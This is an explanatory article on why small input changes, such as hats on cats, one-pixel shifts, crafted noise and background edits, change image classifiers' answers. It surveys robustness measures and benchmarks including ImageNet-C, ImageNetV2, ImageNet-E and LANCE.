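# Why small changes to an input can change a neural network's answer: cats in hats, shifted pixels, crafted noise and altered sound

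## What counts as a small change to an input?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a score to each label on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat", "sombrero" or "fire engine". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the adjustable numbers in the chain, called weights. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 labels.

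These networks label most ordinary photographs correctly, but a network that labels a photograph "tabby cat" may give another label when the cat wears a hat, when the picture moves sideways by one pixel, or when someone adds faint noise computed to mislead it. In the best-known example, which Gokhale reproduces in the university lecture *Robustness of Neural Networks*, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after such noise is added. Small changes can also alter the answers of speech recognisers and of vision-language models, which take an image and a text together and answer in text.

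These changes are small in quite different ways, and a network can cope with one and fail on another. Knowing what the network receives makes them easier to compare.

### From a picture to a label

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers, for red, green and blue. In their Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a photograph of a cat, stored as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255. Many classifiers work on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Dividing by 255 puts every value between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness), and the sizes below are all on that scale. If the values are written as a list, the picture is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Any change to the picture moves it to another point, and the difference between the two lists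 is called the perturbation.

The classifier turns the list of input values into one raw score per label, called the logit. In the simplest design, a linear classifier, each label has its own weight for every input value, and the logit is the weighted sum plus a constant. Li and colleagues calculate logits for a picture of four values, 56, 231, 24 and 2 (on the 0–255 scale). With the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant 1.1, the logit for "cat" is −96.8. The logit for "dog", which has different weights, is higher, at 437.9. A deep network stacks many such weighted sums, with a non-linear step between them.

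A formula called softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

p(label i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose there are three labels, with logits of 4 for "tabby cat", 3 for "Egyptian cat" and 1 for "sombrero". The probabilities are then about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The answer is "tabby cat", with a margin over the runner-up of 1 in logits or about 45 percentage points in probability. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) measure the margin of vision-language models as a gap in log-probability, which is also exactly 1 in this example. They track it because the margin can shrink a good deal before the answer changes.

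When the margin reaches zero, the picture lies on a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one label to another. How far away that boundary is depends on the margin and also on how fast the logits move as the pixels change. The gradient supplies the rate: it is a list with one number per input value, saying how fast an output changes as that value changes. For the linear classifier the gradient of the "cat" logit is simply the row of weights. Raise the fourth value by 1 and the logit rises by 2.0; raise the second by 1 and it falls by 0.5. In a deep network the gradient differs from picture to picture. For a linear classifier the straight-line distance to the boundary between two labels is exact:

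distance = margin in logits / length of the gradient of that margin

So a comfortable margin does not guarantee safety. If the gradient is long, a margin of 1 disappears after a very short move.

### Pixels, geometry and meaning

Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation by the changes in pixel values, in one of two ways. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures. A test of crafted noise sets a limit, called epsilon, on one of these sizes. Wani and colleagues use an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using L-infinity limits of 0.5/255 and 2/255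 and L2 limits of 0.1 and 0.5.

Noise that moves all 150,528 values in the tabby photograph by the full 8/255 has an L2 size of √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2, the largest possible within the limit. A dark hat over pale fur might change each value it covers by 0.4. If the hat covers a tenth of the clean photograph, or about 15,053 values, the L2 size of the change is √15,053 × 0.4, or about 49.

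| Change to the photograph | Values changed | L-infinity size | L2 size | Does a person change the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at the full limit of 8/255 | all | 0.031 | 12.2 | no |
| Hat over a tenth of the image | one in ten | 0.4 | 49 | no |

The hat is four times as large as the noise by one measure and nearly thirteen times as large by the other, though neither measure matters to a person identifying the animal. A test with epsilon at 8/255 therefore covers no hats, so a network could pass it perfectly and still misidentify a cat wearing one.

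Pixel-by-pixel limits are also a poor way to measure shifts and rotations. Suppose a row of four pixels crosses the edge of a dark stripe, with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9. If the picture moves one pixel to the right and another 0.2 enters from the left, the row becomes 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9. The third value has changed by 0.7, more than twenty times the 8/255 limit, although the stripe has moved by less than half a percent of the picture's width. It is more natural to measure such changes geometrically. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) describes each one with three numbers: the horizontal shift, the vertical shift and the angle of rotation.

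*A Closer Look* at the mismatch comes from a whole test set.

*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports the pixel distances between every test image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and slightly scaled, rotated and shifted copies of it. None of the copies fell within the usual limits on pixel distance, though they look much like the originals to a person.

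People care whether a change is small in meaning, but nobody has a formula for that. Engstrom and colleagues explain that the field settled for pixel distances because a rigorous definition of visual similarity would have to capture human perception, whereas two pictures with close enough pixel values do look alike. Pictures that look alike can still be far apart in pixel values, as the shifted stripe shows. Li and colleagues show a portrait and three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a pixel and one tinted, which all lie at the same pixel distance from the original.

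Whether a change alters an input's meaning also depends on the question. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tilted pictures by 30 degrees before asking vision-language models about them. A tilt should not change the answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?", but it may well change the answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?" Similarly, the cat's hat is irrelevant to "Is this a cat?" but is the answer to "What is the cat wearing?" A full costume may hide the cat's stripes, in which case a person would still say it is a cat but could no longer tell whether it is a tabby.

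### Who or what chooses the change

Size leaves out something that matters just as much for predicting errors, namely how the change came about.

A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test inputs that nobody designed to cause errors. For example, few cats in the training photographs may wear hats, while many do in the Christmas pictures that owners later send in. Taori and colleagues use the word "natural" only for datasets of unmodified images.

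A common corruption is an ordinary degradation of an input that is not tailored to the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, simulate fifteen of them and link many to everyday causes: noise from poor light, blur from a moving camera, fog, and JPEG compression artefacts. Taori and colleagues class both corruptions and crafted noise as "synthetic", since both alter existing pictures. That grouping is too coarse for judging risk because fog, unlike crafted noise, does not depend on the network's weights.

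A crafted perturbation depends on the network being attacked, or on another network used in its place. Someone computes or searches for the perturbation to cause an error, and the altered input is called an adversarial example.

The pixels alone therefore can't show whether a change is natural or crafted. A picture of a cat whose owner put a red hat on it is natural, but the same picture is an attack if a tester tried five hundred hats and kept the red one because it made the network answer "fire engine". Some datasets, such as ImageNet-A, fall between the two. Taori and colleagues include it among the natural shifts, and it consists of unedited photographs from the web, but its makers kept only those that one network, a ResNet-50, had mislabelled. A low score on ImageNet-A is evidence that a network fails on some natural photographs, but it is a poor estimate of how often the network fails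 on ordinary ones.

### Average case and worst case

A tester who tries five hundred hats on a cat and counts the worst result will report a much higher error than an owner who tries one hat. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption robustness, which is average performance over changes that occur without regard to the classifier, from adversarial robustness, which is the worst performance under changes tailored to it.

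Suppose 100 cats each pose in ten hats, and the classifier mislabels each cat in exactly one of its hats. The average-case error over the 1,000 photographs is 10%. The worst-case error over the choice of hat is 100%, because every cat has a hat in which the classifier mislabels it.

Engstrom and colleagues measured how rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image affect accuracy on ImageNet. A standard ResNet-50 labelled 75.96% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and 63.39% after one random rotation and shift per picture. When the researchers tested each picture with a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift, and counted it as correct only if the network labelled every version correctly, the score fell to 31.42%.

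That last kind of score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs still labelled correctly under the strongest perturbation found within a stated limit. A weak search makes a model look more robust than it is, so measured robust accuracy is at best an upper bound on the true value. When Engstrom and colleagues searched the same range by following the gradient instead of trying the whole grid, they measured an accuracy of 63.12%, because the search kept getting stuck.

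### Lost accuracy and changed answers

Accuracy before and after a change is the most common measure, but it can be misleading. Taori and colleagues compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a shifted test set with another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets, but its drop is nearly three times as large. Which model is preferable depends on whether one wants more correct answers or a smaller change in accuracy.

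Accuracy can also stay level while many answers change. Take 100 cats, photograph each without and with a hat, and count:

| | Right with the hat | Wrong with the hat |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it (80 cats) | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong without it (20 cats) | 10 | 10, of which 4 get a different wrong label |

Accuracy is 80% both before and after the change, but the flip rate, the share of inputs on which the change alters the answer, is 24%. Of the 100 answers, ten go from right to wrong, ten from wrong to right, and four from one wrong answer to another. Measuring flips doesn't require correct labels, because each answer is compared with the model's own answer to the original input. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, a 2026 paper on vision-language models, also defines flips this way.

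Whether a small change flips the answer depends on both the picture and the model, so *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* calibrates its remedy separately for each model.

Real measurements resemble the table. Wani and colleagues slightly shifted the pictures in a multiple-choice test for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, and obtained 27,944 pairs of answers. In 694 pairs a right answer became wrong, and in 618 a wrong answer became right. Accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.4%, but 6.2% of the answers changed. The same effect can occur when the model changes and the input doesn't. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compressing a language model to save memory can leave its accuracy about the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

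Published flip rates use different denominators. Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered versions of each picture and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another vision-language model, on them. About 7% of the altered versions changed the answer (the average case), but 36% of the pictures had at least one version that did (the worst case over the 27). Hendrycks and Dietterich use "Flip Probability" for the share of answers that changed, and "Flip Rate" for that share divided by the share for AlexNet, an older network. A "Flip Rate" of 58% therefore means that a network's answers changed 58% as often as AlexNet's, not that 58% of its answers changed.

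## What happens when the cat wears a hat or a costume?

A hat changes a classifier's scores in four ways. It covers parts of the animal that raise the score for the right label, such as the ears and the stripes on the forehead. It may also have its own label. Cats seldom wear hats in training photographs, so the hat makes the context unusual. Finally, it replaces some of the visible fur with straw, felt or wool. A full costume has the same effects to a greater degree, and may leave only the face in view.

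The cat in a hat is an illustration. The measurements below come from the edits closest to it that researchers have made to pictures, such as giving an animal a new background, shrinking it, or changing the things around it.

### How a hat turns "tabby" into "sombrero"

Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "tabby" and "sombrero", and gives a bare-headed cat logits of 8 and 5. With two labels, softmax depends only on the margin between them:

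p(tabby) = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))

A margin of 3 gives "tabby" 95.3%. Now put a sombrero on the cat, and suppose that the four effects change the logits as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Effect of the hat | Change in "tabby" logit | Change in "sombrero" logit |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the ears and forehead stripes | −1.0 | 0 |
| Adds a brim and a crown | 0 | +2.5 |
| Breaks the usual context | −0.5 | +0.5 |
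| Replaces fur with straw | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Total | −2.0 | +4.0 |

The logits are now 6 and 9, so the margin is −3 and the classifier answers "sombrero" with 95.3% probability. Its confidence is the same as before, so nobody could spot the change by looking for low-confidence answers.

Suppose instead that the hat lowered the "tabby" logit by 2 and didn't change the "sombrero" logit. The logits would be 6 and 5, and "tabby" would still win with a probability of 73.1%. If the hat only raised the "sombrero" logit by 4, the logits would be 8 and 9, and "sombrero" would win with a probability of 73.1%. In this example, only the added evidence for the hat is enough by itself to change the answer.

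A costume may instead change the answer by hiding the cat's features. A plain grey bodysuit that covers the stripes might lower the "tabby" logit by 5 and leave the "sombrero" logit at 5. The answer would then be "sombrero" with 88.1%, although there is no hat in the picture. Softmax always divides 100% among the listed labels, so a label can win just because its rival's logit has fallen. With 1,000 labels, the winner would more likely be another grey animal.

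The four effects don't add up this neatly in a deep network, because its non-linear steps make each effect depend on the others.

### Is "sombrero" a mistake?

ImageNet's standard scoring accepts only one label per picture, but a picture of a tabby in a sombrero fits two. The list of labels includes several kinds of cat as well as "sombrero", "cowboy hat", "bonnet", "shower cap" and "mortarboard". If the picture's official label is "tabby", the answer "sombrero" counts as an error just as "fire engine" would, although most people would call "sombrero" defensible and "fire engine" absurd.

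Some labels on the list overlap, so a picture of a single object can fit two of them. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) point to pairs such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "notebook" and "laptop". A small change to the picture could switch the answer from one label in a pair to the other without making it any worse.

Other cases are harder to judge. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) reports that an ImageNet classifier sometimes labelled a crayfish in a net "chainlink fence". That answer is wrong, since there is no fence, but the classifier was plainly responding to the net. In the researchers' view, such errors show that the classifier relies too much on accompanying objects and fails to identify the main subject.

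A common alternative to the single-label rule counts an answer as correct if the official label is among the five with the highest scores. The tabby in the hat passes this test because "tabby" has only dropped to second place. But the looser test doesn't suit every use. A cat flap that opens only when the top label is "tabby" would keep this cat out, even though "sombrero" is a defensible label for the image.

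### Clues that only go along with the label

Context matters because a classifier may learn to treat a spurious feature as evidence for a label. A spurious feature is a property correlated with the label in the training data that does not define it.

Neuhaus and colleagues found a hummingbird feeder in 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%. Such feeders appear in no other class of the training photographs. The researchers then gathered photographs of feeders with no hummingbird in them, and four different ImageNet classifiers all answered "hummingbird". They did so even when there were bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet label. The classifiers also answered "freight car" for graffiti alone and "koala" for eucalyptus leaves alone. The researchers kept only photographs that all four classifiers got wrong, so these examples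 show that the error occurs but give little indication of how often.

To find such features, they examined the last step of a network, which multiplies 2,048 internal values by weights and adds the products to get each label's logit. For each label, they looked for the combinations of these products that varied most among the training pictures. For each combination, they then generated an image by computer, starting from plain grey and changing it to make the combination as large as possible. If, for example, the image showed a feeder and no bird, but the network still gave "hummingbird" high confidence, the feature was suspect. One researcher went through all 1,000 labels in about 13 hours, and a second person checked the findings. This left 322 spurious features across 233 labels.

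Why doesn't training get rid of these clues, when the animal itself is a better one? A small calculation makes the reason clear. Let a classifier choose between "tabby" and one other label by adding two clues:

margin = a × animal clue + c × context clue

The two labels are equally common. Each clue is +1 if it points to "tabby" and −1 if it points to the other label. The animal clue is always right, while the context clue is right in 90% of the training pictures. Both weights, a and c, start at zero. Training then raises each weight in proportion to how well its clue agrees with the correct label, and a picture counts more when the classifier still gives more probability to the wrong label.

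At the start, the network assigns the wrong label a probability of 50% for every picture. The push on a is therefore 0.5, and the push on c is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. The context gains weight almost as fast as the animal, although the animal alone would be enough to determine the label.

Later on, the 10% of pictures with a misleading context produce larger errors and push c back down. Once a is large, the probability of the wrong label is roughly exp(−(a + c)) when the clues agree and exp(−(a − c)) when they conflict. The two pushes on c cancel when

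0.9 × exp(−(a + c)) = 0.1 × exp(−(a − c))

which gives c = ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. The weight of the animal goes on growing, but ever more slowly, because the training pictures leave less and less error to correct. The context thus loses influence relative to the animal, but its own weight does not return to zero.

Suppose training stops at a = 3 and c = 1.1. A clearly visible tabby in a misleading context has a margin of 3 − 1.1 = 1.9, so the classifier labels it correctly, as it does every picture in the training set. If a hat hides enough of the cat to cut the animal clue from 1 to 0.3, the margin falls to 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, and the classifier gets the label wrong. This can happen even if the classifier has no label for hats, because the hat only has to weaken the animal clue until the misleading context outweighs it.

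The feeder is a worse case because every feeder in the training set appears with a hummingbird, so no training picture would lower the feeder's weight. The test set comes from the same source, so it can't reveal the problem either.

Broader training data helps somewhat. ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, has separate labels for bird feeders and eucalyptus. To compare classifiers, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, all without the labelled object. For hummingbirds, the score is the chance that a classifier gives a photograph of the bird a higher "hummingbird" probability than a photograph of a birdless feeder. The overall score is the average across the 100 labels, and a perfect score is 1. ConvNeXt-L, a large image network, scored 0.803 after training on standard ImageNet alone and 0.910 after training on ImageNet-21k first. Models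 trained on even larger sets of web images scored at most about 0.92. The collection includes only photographs on which at least two of four reference classifiers failed, so the scores are better for ranking models than for estimating everyday error rates.

### When the cat is the misleading clue

Context can also make a classifier less likely to assign a label. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, studied classifiers trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined each object. These classifiers decide whether each kind of object is present, so a picture can have several correct labels.

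Their main example is the tennis racket. The classifier detected 86.6% of rackets in photographs that included people and only 41.2% in photographs without them. These photographs were unaltered, but rackets without people may also differ in other ways, such as being smaller or half hidden. The researchers therefore ran a second test on photographs containing both, in which they covered the people with grey boxes and left the racket visible. The classifier's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time. The grey boxes are unnatural and may themselves cause some errors. Since the two tests have different weaknesses and agree, the classifier very probably used people as evidence for rackets.

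Plumb and colleagues also found the reverse pattern, in which a classifier treated a cat in the picture as evidence that there was no tie. A classifier may therefore miss the tie in a photograph of a cat wearing one, but the finding doesn't show that a tie makes it miss the cat.

In a follow-up, *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) confirmed the pattern in another way. They mapped a classifier's internal values for pictures containing ties, so that similar pictures lay close together, and coloured each point by the classifier's confidence that there was a tie. Pictures of ties with cats formed a region of low confidence inside a larger one, ties without people. Ties with teddy bears and ties with buses were also weak spots. For the buses, the researchers couldn't tell whether the bus was misleading context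 or the driver's tie was too small to detect.

The same kind of map for ImageNet's "tiger cat" label showed weaker performance on grey cats indoors than on grey cats outdoors or orange cats, so a cat can evidently be hard to classify even without a hat or costume.

The cause of a context effect is easy to misidentify. Earlier work had suggested that ImageNet classifiers recognise a tench, a freshwater fish that anglers like to hold up for the camera, by the hands around it. The follow-up study tested this with 40 new photographs each of tench in people's hands, in nets and underwater. The classifier labelled all 40 correctly in hands, 39 in nets and 35 underwater. It therefore didn't need to see hands, and it did noticeably worse only when the fish was underwater.

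### Changing one thing at a time

Photographs that differ in one respect usually differ in others too. Image generators can avoid this by changing one part of a picture and leaving the rest nearly unchanged.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, applied 11 such edits to 4,352 ImageNet photographs, nearly all of animals, to make 47,872 test pictures. They cut out the animal, filled in the gap behind it, changed either the animal or the background, and used the generator to blend the two. As a control, they also ran pictures through the generator without asking for any change. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for an older and a newer network.

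| Edit | ResNet-50 (92.7% before editing) | ConvNeXt-B (96.4% before editing) |
|---|---|---|
| No change, only regenerated | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| More complex background | 13.4 | 4.9 |
| Random background | 13.3 | 6.0 |
| Animal shrunk to 10% of the image | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% of the image | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% and moved | 26.5 | 12.4 |

The control losses are small, so traces left by the generator explain little of the damage. Backgrounds matter even though every pixel of the animal is still there, so the context effect seen with hats also occurs without them. Shrinking the animal leaves fewer pixels of evidence, much as a costume does, although a shrunken animal still shows all its parts. In the last row, the researchers moved only animals they had already shrunk to 5%, so the loss combines both changes. For ResNet-50, the move added about 5 points and the shrinking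 caused the rest.

ConvNeXt-B lost less than half as much accuracy as ResNet-50 on every edit. Models in the study that were more accurate on the original photographs generally lost less. CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions, fits this pattern. When it chose among ImageNet's labels without further training, it labelled only 80.0% of the original photographs correctly, and it lost 15.3 points to complex backgrounds, more than ResNet-50.

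ImageNet-E changes the animal's surroundings and position, but not the things that appear with it. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) makes a wider range of edits and uses language to choose them. One model writes a caption for a photograph, and a second changes one element of it: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background, or the medium (for example, from a photograph to a sculpture). An image generator then redraws the photograph to match the new caption. A filter discards any caption edit that alters the labelled object.

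In one of their examples, the label is "dog sled" and the edit turns the huskies into schnauzers. ResNet-50 no longer gave the right answer, although a sled pulled by schnauzers is still a dog sled. This is probably because few training pictures show schnauzers pulling sleds. The example is more like a cat in a hat than a change of background is, because the labelled object stays the same while something attached to it becomes unusual.

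They started with photographs from 15 ImageNet classes, 50 from each, and measured these accuracies:

| Model | Original photographs | Regenerated without an edit | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

The losses range from 4 to 8 points. They fall to between 2.6 and 3.6 points if an answer counts as correct when the official label is among the model's top five, which suggests that the right label often was no longer the top answer but still ranked close to it. Changing the background affected the models' confidence most, followed by changing the medium.

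These losses may not be typical, for two reasons. Prabhu and colleagues chose classes for which ImageNet models were known to depend heavily on context, so the average class may suffer less. The edits also sometimes make the original label wrong. Fifteen people checked a sample of 50 edited pictures and judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. The remaining 5% is large enough to matter against a loss of 4 to 8 points. When an edit turns a typewriter into a stapler, a classifier is right to stop answering "space bar", but the test counts this as an error.

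### Fur, straw and outline

A hat also changes the texture and outline of a cat's head. Wiles and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, describe test pictures that Geirhos and colleagues built with the outline of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A classifier that labels this picture "elephant" is relying on texture, whereas a person would generally go by the outline. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, such as ResNet-50, are biased towards texture.

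This bias has the same source as the others. Nearly every training picture of a cat shows fur, so a network can do well by detecting fur without learning much about a cat's shape. It may then fail to recognise a sphynx, which has no fur, or a tabby in a knitted jumper.

A method known as SIN tries to reduce a network's reliance on texture by repainting the training pictures in many artistic styles. Surface texture then no longer predicts the label, so the network has to rely more on shape. A ResNet-50 trained this way did better on pictures with ordinary degradation such as blur and noise, with a corruption error of 69.3 against 76.7 for the standard version (lower is better). But when Li and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-E, it did slightly worse than standard training. The SIN network lost 24.2 points when the animal shrank to 5% of the image, compared with 21.3 for the standard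 network, and an average of 17.0 points over the edits, compared with 15.7.

In one error, the network mistook a sea urchin for an acorn. A heat map of the parts of the picture that drove the decision showed that it was based on the right object. The urchin and its shadow together had the outline of an acorn, but the urchin's texture would have distinguished it from one. A ResNet-50 trained to use both shape and texture did better than the other two networks, with an average loss of 14.2 points.

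A preference for shape therefore won't help a network recognise every dressed-up cat. It should help with a tight knitted jumper, which changes the texture and keeps the outline, but much less with a sombrero, which hides the ears and changes the head's outline.

### Searching for the combinations that fail

ImageNet-E tests a fixed list of edits, but nobody can list in advance everything a cat might wear or stand next to. Wiles and colleagues automated the search for failures. They had an image generator produce pictures from a plain caption, such as "a realistic photograph of a Persian cat", and collected those that a ResNet-50 mislabelled. A captioning model then described these pictures. They used each description as a new prompt and checked whether the ResNet-50 mislabelled the resulting pictures more often than those made from the plain caption.

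| Generated picture | Any wrong answer | One particular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 0.00022% "snow leopard" |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | 0.0032% "snow leopard" |
| Persian cat walking in snow | 8.15% | 0.016% "snow leopard" |
| Fly | 0.48% | 0.0014% "bee" |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | 0.72% "bee" |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 0.00047% "chainlink fence" |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | 1.73% "chainlink fence" |

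Adding a flower to a picture of a fly makes the network about 500 times as likely to answer "bee", but it still gives that answer for fewer than one such picture in a hundred. The flower therefore has a large relative effect but rarely causes this error. Because such errors are rare, studying them took many pictures, and the first row alone required 9.1 million generated cats.

For the Persian cat, the automatic search found the green background but missed the snow, which is far more damaging. This kind of search can prove that a failure exists, but it can't rule out others.

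The percentages almost certainly understate the errors on real photographs, presumably because generated cats are more typical and better posed. The same network mislabelled 16% of the real Persian cats in ImageNet's test set. The researchers also ran a small check with 30 real photographs for each search phrase. The number of flies labelled "bee" rose from none to two when the fly was on a flower, and the number of crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" rose from none to four when the crayfish was in a net. These changes are in the same direction as with the generated images, but 30 photographs are too few to establish a rate.

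Weaknesses that involve specific combinations, such as a cat in a sombrero, are the hardest to find. To study blind spots, Plumb and colleagues planted known weaknesses in classifiers by mislabelling part of the training data, then tested how many of them automatic methods could recover. The best method found 88% in simple drawings of coloured shapes but 48% in real photographs, even under a more lenient standard. On the photographs, all the methods did worse when the weakness concerned a pair of things, such as elephants with people, than when it concerned one kind of object, such as zebras.

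*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes a newer approach, in which a language-model agent proposes an explanation, generates or edits pictures to test it, and measures the classifier's scores. For the hatted cat, it might propose that "tabby" scores depend on a bare head. It would then create one set of tabbies without hats, which should score high, and another with hats, which should score low. If the scores didn't differ as predicted, it would revise the explanation and try again, for up to ten rounds. Most runs needed two to four.

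To test the agent against known answers, the researchers made 130 models with 18 types of built-in dependence. Each combines an ordinary object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when a chosen attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, is missing. The agent did better when it repeatedly checked its own work. When the researchers used it to examine existing models, it reported that CLIP recognised teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving scenes, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

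These findings are about scores, and a lower score does not necessarily change the answer. A pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk may still score well above the detector's threshold.

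## How much accuracy is lost on ordinary new or degraded pictures?

Edited pictures show the effect of one change at a time, but not how many errors a classifier makes on the photographs people actually take. To measure that, researchers build new test sets and compare accuracy on them with accuracy on ImageNet's own test pictures. The five best-known sets date from 2019 and 2020. ImageNet-C contains degraded copies of ImageNet pictures, and ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. ObjectNet shows objects in odd poses and rooms. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a network had misclassified, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

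The losses range from about 11 percentage points on ImageNetV2 to nearly all of the accuracy on ImageNet-A. Much of that difference comes from how the pictures in each set were chosen.

### Blur, fog and compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying their fifteen simulated corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 pictures normally used to test ImageNet classifiers. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) gives the total as 3.75 million pictures (15 × 5 × 50,000). Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to use corruptions that are new to the network. They supply four others for tuning, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens.

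Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the share of pictures a network mislabels under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen corruption errors, written as a percentage. Suppose a network mislabels 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of pictures at the five levels of fog, and AlexNet mislabels 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The network's corruption error for fog is the sum of its error rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, which is 250/350, or 71%. The network therefore makes 71% as many errors on foggy pictures as AlexNet does, although it mislabels only 50% of them on average.

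A network can have a low mCE just because it makes few errors on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative mCE, which compares how much worse networks get on corrupted pictures. It subtracts the clean error from every term before dividing.

| Network | Error on clean pictures | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
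| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures because it makes fewer on clean ones. Its error rate rises slightly more than AlexNet's when the pictures get worse. The ResNeXt networks make fewer errors than ResNet-50 on corrupted pictures, and their error rates also rise less. ResNeXt-50 beats ResNet-50 by only 1 point on clean pictures but by 8.5 points on mean corruption error (mCE), and the larger ResNeXt-101 does better still.

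Taori and colleagues averaged plain accuracy over a somewhat longer list of corruptions. AlexNet fell from 56.5% on clean pictures to 21.6% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 41.6%, so each lost about 35 points. EfficientNet-B8, a much stronger network whose training included crafted noise, fell from 85.4% to 71.9%.

These averages don't estimate the error on an owner's cat photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but mCE weights all fifteen equally, and the most severe versions nearly destroy the picture. Most cat photographs are taken indoors, where brightness changes are common and snow is rare. ResNet-50's corruption error is relatively low for brightness (57) and high for frosted-glass blur (89).

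### A second test set made like the first

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested classifiers on new, unaltered pictures. To build their test set, ImageNetV2, they repeated ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's, hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and drew 10,000 pictures from those that passed.

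Every classifier did worse on it:

| Classifier | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (the best in 2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The best network's accuracy on the looser top-five test fell from 96% to 90%. The winners of ImageNet's annual competition had scored 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the loss equalled roughly five years of progress.

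Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. Chance is too weak, since with 10,000 pictures it moves a score by about 1 point either way. A second possibility was that a decade of tuning had fitted the networks to the particular pictures in the old test set. In that case the newest networks, which had been through the most tuning, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well:

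accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × accuracy on the original set − 20.2

The slope is above 1, so each point gained on the old test came with more than a point on the new one. The remaining explanation was the third, that the new pictures were slightly harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest pictures from their candidate pool, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

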